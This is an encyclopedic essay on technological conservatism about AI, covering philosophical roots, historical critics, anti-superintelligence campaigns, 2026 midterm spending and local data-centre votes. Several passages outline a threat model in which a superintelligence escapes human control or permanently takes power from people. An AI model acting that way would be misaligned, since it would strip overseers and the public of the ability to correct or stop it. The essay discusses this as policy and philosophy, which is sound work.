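# Technological Conservatism on AI: Caution, Human Control and Opposition to AGI and Superintelligence

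## What technological conservatism means when applied to AI

Technological conservatism on AI is the view that a society should not take an irreversible technological step it cannot control, and that building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence would be such a step. It puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces a far-reaching technology, and prefers to keep what exists when nobody could undo the change. People who hold this view include socialists, religious traditionalists, national populists and AI researchers. They agree on little else, and few of them call themselves technological conservatives, which is an analyst's label.

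Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, finds no clear definition in use and sets a higher bar, taking the term to mean, broadly, AI that can do all cognitive tasks at the level of any human. Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. An idea that Thomas traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 links the two. A machine as good as its designers at designing machines could design a better one, which could do the same again, so superintelligence might follow soon after AGI.

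Alignment means that an AI system has the goals its makers or users intend. It differs from controllability, which is people's ongoing ability to understand, direct, correct and stop a system, whatever its goals. Makers might be unable to switch off a system even if it has exactly the goals they intended.

### Three senses of conservatism

Conservatism in its oldest sense is a disposition to prefer what has been tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* distinguishes the ordinary human fear of sudden change, which has always existed, from the self-conscious outlook that most scholars date from Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution. Burke argued that institutions carry practical wisdom that nobody can fully put into words, so a planner who replaces them does not know what he is throwing away. He accepted gradual reform, and even thought that a state needs some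 means of change to survive, but he set a test for any large project: "I must see the means of correcting the plan." The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott described the same disposition more personally in a 1956 lecture, quoted in Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher*: to be conservative is "to prefer the familiar to the unknown".

Applied to AI, the disposition favours systems whose faults people have already learned to live with over untried kinds of system. Burke's test is more demanding, since anyone who proposes to build a superintelligence would have to show how people could correct it if the plan went wrong. But this sense of conservatism supports slow steps better than refusal, because untried systems become familiar as people gain experience with them. In the passage that *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative* reproduces, the disposition is strongest where people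 have much to enjoy and an "evident risk of loss", and weak where the present offers little. A patient with an incurable disease may therefore feel none of the reluctance that a comfortable professional feels.

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1957), in *Conservatism as an Ideology*, defined conservatism as the argument that supporters of established institutions make when someone fundamentally challenges them. He chose this definition over two others, which treated conservatism as the creed of the aristocracy that opposed the French Revolution or as a set of universally valid values such as order and balance. Conservatism in Huntington's sense has no ideal of its own, and people of almost any creed can use it. Schliesser (2023), in *Huntington, the woke, and Radicalization*, reads it as a second-best strategy for people who want to keep the same institutions without agreeing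 on the values behind them, and quotes Huntington's remark that conservatism "may well be necessary for the defense of liberal institutions".

That describes the opposition to AGI rather well. Paid work, the professions, schools, courts and elected governments all depend on people doing most of a society's thinking, and a trade unionist and a bishop can defend them together for different reasons. But Huntington wrote that a true conservative defends an institution against "a real and imminent threat", and he mocked the "New Conservatives" of the 1950s for inventing enemies out of abstract "isms". This defence is therefore only as strong as the evidence that AGI is a real prospect.

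The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave conservatism its most exact definition. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He gave three reasons: people value particular things, not just the amount of value in them; they value some things because of their own relation to them; and they should simply accept some things as given. Cohen found it repugnant to treat nothing as given, which he said shows an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" (quoted in Quigley, 2024, *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*). Quigley gives the example of marriage, where a person should not be ready to exchange a spouse for someone with similar but better features. If an AI system could one day teach or govern somewhat better than people do, Cohen's bias would still count in favour of keeping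 human teachers and human governments.

Philosophers dispute whether Cohen's grounds support his conclusion. Quigley reports that Samuel Scheffler imagines a painter who cares about individual paintings, not the total amount of artistic value, yet might destroy one of her own works to make a new one that she knows will be worse. She values particular things without favouring those that already exist. In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien (2021) agrees that Cohen's own examples do not establish a bias towards existing things, and offers a cleaner example that compares two possible histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until it ceases at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into being at that moment and lasts for ever. The durations are equal, but only the first history contains a loss. Anyone who prefers the second has an intuition that supports Cohen.

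According to Quigley, Cohen conceded that his principle favours keeping a newly created thing over restoring the old one it replaced. Applied to AI, the principle therefore counts against creating AGI, but would count in favour of keeping an AGI once it existed and had value.

The three senses of conservatism lead to different responses to a hypothetical superintelligence that everyone knew to be safe and that people could withdraw at any time. The Burkean would have little reason to oppose trying it. Huntington's defender would still object if it displaced parliaments and courts, and Cohen's conservative would object if it replaced valuable human practices, even with better ones.

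### The four commitments

Four commitments mark out technological conservatism on AI from conservatism in general:

- The burden of proof lies with the innovator.
- Irreversible steps need a special warrant.
- Human control is a condition of building.
- AGI or superintelligence fails that condition.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", signed by thousands of people, is a well-known example of placing the burden of proof on developers. Its central demand, quoted in an opinion essay in the Utah newspaper Deseret News, is that developers build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Developers of most consumer software, by contrast, can release it while its effects are still in doubt, and regulators step in after someone has shown harm.

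An innovator can usually meet the burden of proof by releasing a product, watching its effects, and withdrawing it if it does damage. When withdrawal is impossible, the results of such a trial come too late to be useful, so the innovator needs another justification, such as stronger evidence in advance or the consent of the people who will have to live with the result.

The demand for human control goes further than any of the three senses of conservatism. A Burkean weighs one danger against another. Cohen refused to say how much weight his own principle should carry, because he cared "more about what ingredients should go into the cake" than about the proportions. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes this passage and partly disputes it. The demand for human control, however, is that people should not build a system they could not correct or stop, however large the expected benefit.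 None of the three conservatisms justifies so absolute a condition, so technological conservatives need a separate argument for it.

Unlike the other three commitments, the claim that AGI or superintelligence fails the condition is a claim of fact. Some who hold it think AGI fails now but might pass later, while others think superintelligence could never pass. Someone might believe people could keep control of an AGI but would lose control to a superintelligence. A person who accepts the other three commitments but rejects this one has no conservative reason to stop.

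### Positions that resemble it

Party conservatism is a separate matter, and Huntington restricted his essay to conservative theory, setting aside parties and policies. This difference is visible on the American right. The Deseret News essay answers the commentator Ben Shapiro, who had presented public resistance to AI and data centres as proof that the left hates innovation. Its author, a religious conservative, replies that wariness of revolutions is the older conservative instinct and that some leaders of the right have become "too progressive". She accepts the burden of proof but thinks there is no realistic way to stop AI entirely and asks for sensible limits, which puts her outside the stricter view.

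People often call opponents of the AI industry Luddites. The historical Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) describes them as labour activists, at a time when unions were illegal, who attacked specific machines that threatened skilled livelihoods. They were fighting over wages and craft, and the machines were already in use. Technological conservatives object to a system before anyone has built it, because they think nobody could control it, and many of them use present-day AI without complaint. Neo-Luddism, the modern movement that regards much of industrial technology as harmful to human life, is broader still, since a neo-Luddite would object even to a perfectly controllable machine if it eroded a community's way of living.

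Bioconservatism is opposition to the use of biotechnology to remake human beings, for instance through genetic enhancement or extreme life extension. Bioconservatives want to preserve human nature, while technological conservatives on AI want to preserve human authority over machines outside the body. Both concerns apply to proposals to upload minds into computers, but a person can hold one view without the other. For example, someone who would gladly take a drug to live to 150 can consistently oppose superintelligence.

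Technical AI safety research starts from a premise that technological conservatives share. The UK government's Alignment Project, for example, holds that today's methods for training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". Its sponsors conclude that someone should fund better methods, while a technological conservative concludes that nobody should build those systems until those methods exist. Many researchers accept both conclusions, but a person can work on alignment without having a view on whether anyone should build AGI.

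Technological conservatives differ from critics who think that AGI takes up too much of the debate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) call AGI and superintelligence hypothetical and deny that either is inevitable, though they do not call AGI a myth. They make three criticisms. The first is that talk of AGI treats a speculative assumption as settled and makes all other policy fit around it. The second is that estimates of the probability of extinction present personal judgments as if they were observed frequencies, and that even a 1% chance, once multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs any present concern. The third is that the focus on extinction looks neutral, because everybody opposes extinction, but draws attention and money away from discrimination, surveillance and the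 environmental cost of data centres.

The charge about probabilities applies most strongly to people who argue from expected value. It has less force against someone who treats human control as a requirement, because that person does not rely on such a calculation. The charge of inevitability hardly applies to technological conservatives. Loi and colleagues want governments to treat AGI as one outcome that policy may promote or avoid, and technological conservatives propose avoiding it. The main disagreement is about urgency. For AlgorithmWatch, even a campaign against superintelligence keeps the focus on a speculative system. Under Huntington's condition, if AGI is not a real prospect, its opponents have repeated the mistake of his New Conservatives and armed themselves against an "ism".

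### Hard cases

An essay in the American magazine Compact presents Senator Bernie Sanders, the country's best-known socialist, as almost the only American politician to act like a conservative on AI. Sanders has proposed a pause on AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The essay defines conservatism as a preference for the devil you know, which would include anyone who is nervous about AI. The four commitments are stricter, but Sanders appears to meet them, since a permanent ban makes little sense unless people could neither control superintelligence nor undo its creation. His socialism is compatible with this conservatism because he can want to redistribute what workers earn and also want human work to continue, and Cohen held both attitudes.

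By contrast, a Republican who wants AI as fast as possible is not a technological conservative. The closest thing on the American right to a developed argument for that speed is *The Conservative Futurist* (2023) by James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He advocates full speed on AI and blames precautionary thinking since the 1970s for decades of lost growth. *Accelerating to Where?*, a review in The New Atlantis, a journal itself sympathetic to conservatism, praises many of his proposals but finds no conservatism in them beyond a celebration of free markets. Pethokoukis puts the burden of proof on those who would slow things down, which alone places him outside technological conservatism, whatever his party.

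The Amish are harder to place because they hold the general stance without the specific claims about AI. Prospect, drawing on the writer Kevin Kelly, describes how church elders discuss what a new technology is likely to do to family, community and spiritual life, and then experiment. Some workshops run sophisticated pneumatic tools. Telephones are allowed in sheds but not in the house, and when mobile phones arrived, some communities tried restricting them to buggies. No other group applies the burden of proof so thoroughly, and the Amish still adopt a good deal of technology. But their method relies on being able to try a technology and withdraw it, and on each community's freedom to decide for itself. Technological conservatives think a superintelligence would allow neither, because nobody could restrict or withdraw it, and one company's decision to build it would decide for everyone.

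Some AI executives want both superintelligence and human control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Loi and colleagues point out that OpenAI has funded research on the alignment and safety of superhuman systems since 2023. An executive in this position treats control as an engineering problem to solve along the way. He shares the conservative's commitment only if he would stop when the system was ready but the control problem was still unsolved. In that case, he accepts human control as a condition and disputes only the claim that AGI must fail to meet it. If he would go ahead anyway, he hopes for control but does not require it.

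### The rival axis of "up" and "down"

Some writers sort the same people into "up" and "down". The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, proposed these terms in a 1973 manifesto as a replacement for left and right. In his scheme, up-wingers accept no human limit as permanent, and everyone else, from conservatives to radicals, is down. Later versions define the terms differently. Thomas describes one in which "up" means proactionary, or inclined to push innovation forward, and "down" means precautionary and environmentally minded. Pethokoukis uses the pair for optimism and pessimism about growth. Zimmer, in *A New Political Compass*, divides people by how they see life. Those on the up side see it as an information process to expand, and those on the down side see it as a complex system to keep in balance.

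Zimmer's version of the axis groups people oddly on the question of superintelligence. He places the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, on the up side along with mainstream transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, complains in Zimmer's essay that the technology elite regards the ordinary person as a "digital serf", yet he may have no place on the axis, because Zimmer reserves it for people who have moved their allegiance from humanity to life as a whole. A person's position on the axis depends on where they want technology to lead in the end, whereas the four commitments concern what anyone must show before taking the next step. A transhumanist who hopes to live for centuries can therefore agree with Bannon and Sanders on the commitments.

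## How the current formed and who belongs to it

The idea that people could lose control of their machines is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. It applied the argument of *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler wrote that machines were improving far faster than any animal, with people doing the breeding, feeding and repairing, and that people would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, it only proved that people were already servants. Butler was at least half joking, but his last point implies that a society can refuse a technology only while it can still manage without it. Opponents of AGI now give the same reason for acting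 early.

### Wiener, Weizenbaum and Winner

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), turned the worry into a technical argument. By 1960 a draughts program had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote it. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* that year, Wiener argued that a fast enough machine could finish its work before anyone understood what it was doing, so people might switch it off too late. Its makers therefore had to be sure in advance that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

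Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions. This hardly answers Wiener's fear that a machine would faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal. In present-day terms, Wiener asked for alignment because he expected human control to fail.

Joseph Weizenbaum objected even to machines that worked as intended. In the 1960s, as a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with programs like it. *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that work such as judging a court case or treating a patient calls for judgment that comes from living a human life, and that people should not hand such work to computers even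 if computers could do it. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, called the book moralistic and incoherent, and thought that a computer could in principle be told anything a judge knows. Even if McCarthy was right about that, it would not refute Weizenbaum's claim, which was about what people ought to delegate.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner explained how people could lose control through drift, without any machine acting against them. Large technical systems have consequences that nobody chose, and people then adjust their aims to suit what the systems can do. Winner called this adjustment "reverse adaptation". A school, for example, might come to teach whatever its computers can mark. He suggested taking a technology apart, or doing without it for a while, to learn how people had come to depend on it. Like the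 Amish trials of new technology, this works only for things that people can still switch off.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the first prominent technologist to argue from such worries that some technologies should not be developed. His article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Joy argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large state programme, while these technologies would mostly require knowledge, so small groups could use them. He also warned that their products might copy themselves, so a single accident could keep growing. He expected computers to reach roughly human-level processing power within about thirty years.

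Joy also quoted a passage by Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more of their decisions until switching them off would amount to suicide. Butler had made the same point about dependence, but humorously. Joy condemned Kaczynski but took his argument seriously.

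Joy's answer was relinquishment, or giving up a line of technology before it is built. He wanted societies to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as proof that a government could do it. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and refuse harmful work, and governments would check one another's compliance. Joy thought the atomic scientists' project had moved beyond their control, and he wanted people to do the thinking beforehand this time.

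Critics objected to the proposal for different reasons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on their treatment had stopped because somebody might one day misuse it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision because he projected the technology's development without considering how societies respond to it. Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism, denied that people lose their humanity by extending their abilities. In 2010 the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that prohibition would fail because AI research has many uses and is easy to hide, and because scientists who swore to abstain would face pressure from governments and temptation from profits. He preferred to help friendly AI develop faster than other kinds.

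Kurzweil's objection is strong against Joy, who wanted to restrict whole fields, and weaker against later campaigners who would stop only AGI or superintelligence and leave medical AI alone. Brown and Duguid assume that societies have time to respond, which Wiener doubted. McGinnis's objection applies to any ban, however dangerous the technology. Joy won few converts at the time. In 2008 *Wired* reported that none of his three technologies had come near the level his scenario required.

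### From open letters to campaigns

Relinquishment had no organisation behind it until chatbots made AI a subject of everyday conversation. In an open letter in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, signed it, as did Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners have quoted the companies' warnings against them ever since.

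The letter also led people to form standing groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 as a volunteer movement that holds street protests and calls for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems. ControlAI, founded in London the same year, focuses on legislators, and by the end of 2025 more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The demands grew stricter, from the six-month pause in the 2023 letter to a prohibition, with conditions for lifting it, in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025.

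In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 33 principles. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), they include keeping humans in charge of AI, preserving people's agency and liberty, and holding AI companies responsible for the effects of their products. A person could accept these three principles without supporting any ban.

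The institute brought its allies together in Washington on 15 September 2026 for the Pro-Human Assembly, where nearly 300 people heard Sanders and then Bannon speak. Sanders warned of AI that surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control, and hoped that President Trump and President Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who told the audience "We're not doomers", wanted to end exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. NPR observed that the two showed little sign of agreeing on regulation. Their disagreement is a practical problem for the alliance because the treaty Sanders wants would need China's cooperation, which Bannon's measures would make harder to get.

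### Religious and populist conservatives

American conservatives have no common position on AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides them into three camps. The Skeptics come mostly from the religious and populist right, and include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. They fear that AI will take workers' jobs, harm children and local communities, and concentrate power in a tiny, unaccountable elite, a future Steve Bannon calls "technofeudalism". Many remember the factory closures of the 1980s to 2000s, and many draw on Christian social thought, including the recent papal encyclical on technology.

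The techno-optimists, often called accelerationists, want to build AI as fast as possible and think any hesitation helps China. They are the smallest camp, but they have money and held the leading positions on AI in the Trump administration. Most elected Republicans belong to a large, pro-business middle camp that usually sides with the optimists but makes small concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their electricity.

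The Skeptics are the closest of these to technological conservatism, but many do not hold its full position. Their usual proposals, such as keeping minors away from chatbots or restricting data centres, deal with existing AI. The American Conservative also finds that they lack a coherent positive vision and are vague about what to do for displaced workers, a subject Republicans find awkward.

For a short time the religious right and Silicon Valley were allies. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a "tech–family alliance" in which technology would help parents work from home and give every child a patient AI tutor. *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published in The New Atlantis, declares that project over and argues that the two sides held incompatible ideas of what a person is. Traditionalists hold what the economist Thomas Sowell called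 a constrained vision, in which people are finite, belong to particular families and places, and find meaning within those limits. AI's promoters offer skill without apprenticeship and a new identity whenever someone wants one.

This difference became politically important over jobs. The author recalls an investor who predicted a flood of new small businesses but, when pressed for an example, offered only AI replacements for call centres. A mother of three who loses her call-centre job needs work at once and cannot wait for a basic income that may never come. The two sides had worked together despite their philosophical differences until jobs and the administration's attempts to stop states regulating AI forced a choice, though The New Atlantis calls the collapse of their alliance inevitable. The essay still welcomes technology aimed at particular human goals, such as curing cancer.

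The National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025 gave opponents of superintelligence a hearing among people close to the government. About 1,200 people registered, including many administration staff. Hawley spoke about AI and unemployment, and other speakers discussed AI censorship and transhumanism. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in his talk that superintelligence would ruin what conservatives value. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, a post on the forum LessWrong, geoffreymiller (2025) wrote that he went because most AI safety advocates lean left and were neglecting possible allies while Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

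In the first reply to Miller's post, Kaj Sotala, a forum member who liked the idea of reaching conservatives, objected that Miller had attacked both the AI industry and the "rationalists", the community from which much AI safety research came. Sotala worried that conservative listeners might then dismiss the people who had worked longest on the problem. Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough, so everyone associated with building AGI had to face moral stigma. He added that technical safety work often only makes companies look responsible. Technological conservatives who take Miller's side risk losing the support of the researchers whose work backs their own claim that nobody could control a superintelligence.

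### Socialists, unions and people inside the industry

On the socialist left, people who fear losing control of AI are also angry about who makes the decisions. Sanders told the Assembly that the public has had almost no say in AI and that executives driven by profit decide instead. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that at the bill's launch Sanders spoke of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and of dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system. Casar stressed that the bill would not ban other AI, and looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

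Not all allies who share these fears support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the two men deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that he preferred "a more measured approach".

Unions mainly want to protect livelihoods, usually through contracts. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike won terms that bar studios from requiring writers to use AI. The writers were limiting how employers use a system that already exists, which puts them closer to the historical Luddites than to people who want to stop AGI. Younger workers look further ahead. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo describes union members in Michigan who feared spending years and going into debt to learn a trade that AI would then take over. These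 workers have reason to oppose even a perfectly controllable AGI, because it could still replace them.

The main fear among AI researchers is loss of control over AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Employees of AI laboratories also fear that their employers will hide what they know. In 2024 a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public without retaliation, and other employees have since signed a letter in favour of slower development. Few of these people want AI research to end. They matter to the alliance because they can say from experience how little the developers understand their own systems.

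### Worry about AI and support for a ban

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to worry about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned, including 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, and 10% were more excited. But "daily life" suggests chatbots and faked videos more than superintelligence, and people can be concerned about AI without wanting to ban it.

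The Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. 64% thought people should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Because the 64% combines conditional and permanent opposition, it doesn't show how many want a permanent ban. The institute is an advocacy group, and few respondents would say they want something unproven and uncontrollable. The result is better evidence that Americans want developers to prove superintelligence is safe and controllable than that they support a particular law.

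### Money in the 2026 campaign

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

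They spent much of this on the race of one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. NDTV Profit gives slightly higher figures for that race, with $15 million from Public First for him and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores's defeat was a victory for Leading the Future, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned further $25 million. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

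Leading the Future could still claim that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. This is weak evidence of which cause was more popular, because Leading the Future gave heavily to candidates in safe seats. It lost some riskier races, including a Senate race in South Carolina on which it spent $4.1 million.

This was mostly a contest between two parts of the AI industry, and neither network opposes building AGI. Outright critics spent much less. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that the Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent just over $1 million against each of two candidates, both of whom lost. Elon Musk spent more than anyone else. NDTV Profit puts his total above $445 million, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) puts it at $474 million, for Republicans,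 conservative groups and candidates who favour AI. In the local contests over data centres, the campaign group Data Center Resistance estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1. If this activist estimate is even roughly right, the companies and their allies got very little for their money.

### The midterms and the data-centre votes

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI was only a small part of the reason. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign about the cost of living and perceived corruption, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* adds the Iran war. Data centres were an issue in some major races. Texas and Georgia elected Democratic governors who had campaigned partly on a moratorium on building them, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers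 Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Greg Abbott, the defeated governor of Texas, had once promised to make his state the centre of AI development but later announced a halt to new permits.

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. In Mills's account, they approved 27 that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, which rejected an extra review of data centres and other projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

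Some headlines treated these votes as a national verdict. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) is an example, but the votes were held in towns and cities, and the article counts at least six outright bans. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many measures were narrow. The most common kind limited a facility's electrical demand, usually to 25 megawatts, and some restrictions lasted only 180 days. One Kansas measure was much stricter and imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

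These votes are weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence, because nobody asked them about it. A town that limits a data centre to 25 megawatts is trying to protect its electricity supply and its residents' bills. Someone who wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible, but in another state, could have voted for every restriction, and someone who wanted a worldwide ban might have voted against one to gain local tax revenue. The places that voted also weren't typical. Capital B reports that citizens started more than half of the measures, so many votes took place where opponents had already organised.

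Some evidence suggests that the votes were about more than bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which people who expect AI to do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while people who expect it to help were more open to one. Most Republicans also opposed one. In focus groups that Mills describes, people called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used to spy on them. These responses amount to a general distrust of AI and the companies behind it. A voter who shares that distrust could support a ban on superintelligence, or could want only cheaper electricity and stronger privacy law.

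Pollsters also got very different results when they asked how much AI mattered. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Yet the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said at the event Mills covered that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be true, because a voter can rate half a dozen issues as major but will usually put prices or corruption first when asked what decided their vote.

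After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a federal regulator, a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, warns against treating the data-centre votes as support for such a ban, since the towns were deciding on permits and costs. The new Congress could pass rules on data centres and electricity with more confidence that voters want them than it could a superintelligence ban, but Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation.

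## The argument for caution and the cost of delay

Sanders, Bannon and the researchers who share their fears can all use the same argument for caution. Nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, and it might do something irreversible, such as killing everyone or permanently taking power from people. People normally make a technology safe by trial and error, but that fails if the first serious error can't be undone. So anyone who wants to build a superintelligence must first show that it is safe.

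Critics have attacked every step of the argument. Their strongest objection is to the conclusion, because waiting for proof can also cause irreversible harm, the deaths of people whom better medicine might have saved.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

The physicist Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a superintelligence would notice possibilities that people miss, so people should not expect to foresee what it could do. A beginner can likewise be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move.

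Sceptics reply that a danger nobody can describe is no reason to stop, and they ask for a detailed, plausible scenario. Nielsen thinks this is a fair request but explains why it is hard to meet. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not require a superintelligence. A convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. Anyone who could write down a workable route to human extinction also has good reason not to publish it. These reasons explain why the scenarios lack detail, but they are not evidence that the danger is real, and unforeseeable consequences could also be wonderful.

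Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when a hopeful forecast and a gloomy one conflict, the gloomy one should count for more. Earlier generations could judge an action by experience, because its effects stayed close to them. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, so experience is a poor guide. Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine what they stand to lose to find out what they must protect. He also thought that humanity can live without the best outcome but cannot recover from the worst. He concluded that nobody may gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology philosophy and faith*).

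Taken literally, this rule would let anyone veto anything by imagining a disaster. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists checked the argument, found it wrong and went ahead, and few people now think they should have given the fear extra weight. A defender of Jonas can reply that the worse forecast deserves extra weight only if there is a credible mechanism for it. For superintelligence, the main mechanism is that people would lose control, so the force of his rule depends on how strong the evidence for that is.

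According to Claremont Review of Books, Jonas was arguing against the belief that people must improve their lot whatever the consequences. He objected to staking everything on improving a life that was already bearable, but allowed that leaders may take extreme risks to escape a disaster. An opponent can therefore accept his rule but deny that the present human condition is bearable.

### Losses nobody can undo

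Some irreversible losses would be far less severe than extinction. A society that handed its courts and schools to machines might be unable to take them back a generation later, because nobody would remember how to run them. Given Cohen's bias towards existing value, this would be a loss even if the machines did the work better.

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, then both at Oxford, proposed the reversal test, a way to tell good reasons for keeping things as they are from mere attachment. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity is asked whether it would be good to reduce it. If they reject that too, they should explain why the current level happens to be the best one. Bostrom and Ord were writing about human intelligence, which few people want to lower, even among those who object to raising it.

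The reversal test applies easily to AI. Many people who oppose superintelligence would not scrap today's chatbots, yet AI is unlikely to have reached its ideal level just as they began to worry about it. They can answer that building superintelligence may be irreversible. A society that scrapped its chatbots could rebuild them within a few years, but one that built a superintelligence might be unable to undo it. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks of a change can justify keeping the status quo, so opponents can think today's AI is far from ideal and still refuse the next step.

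A person cannot give this answer if they would refuse even a superintelligence known to be safe and easy to withdraw. Cohen would have admitted the bias but denied that it was a mistake.

### What waiting can teach

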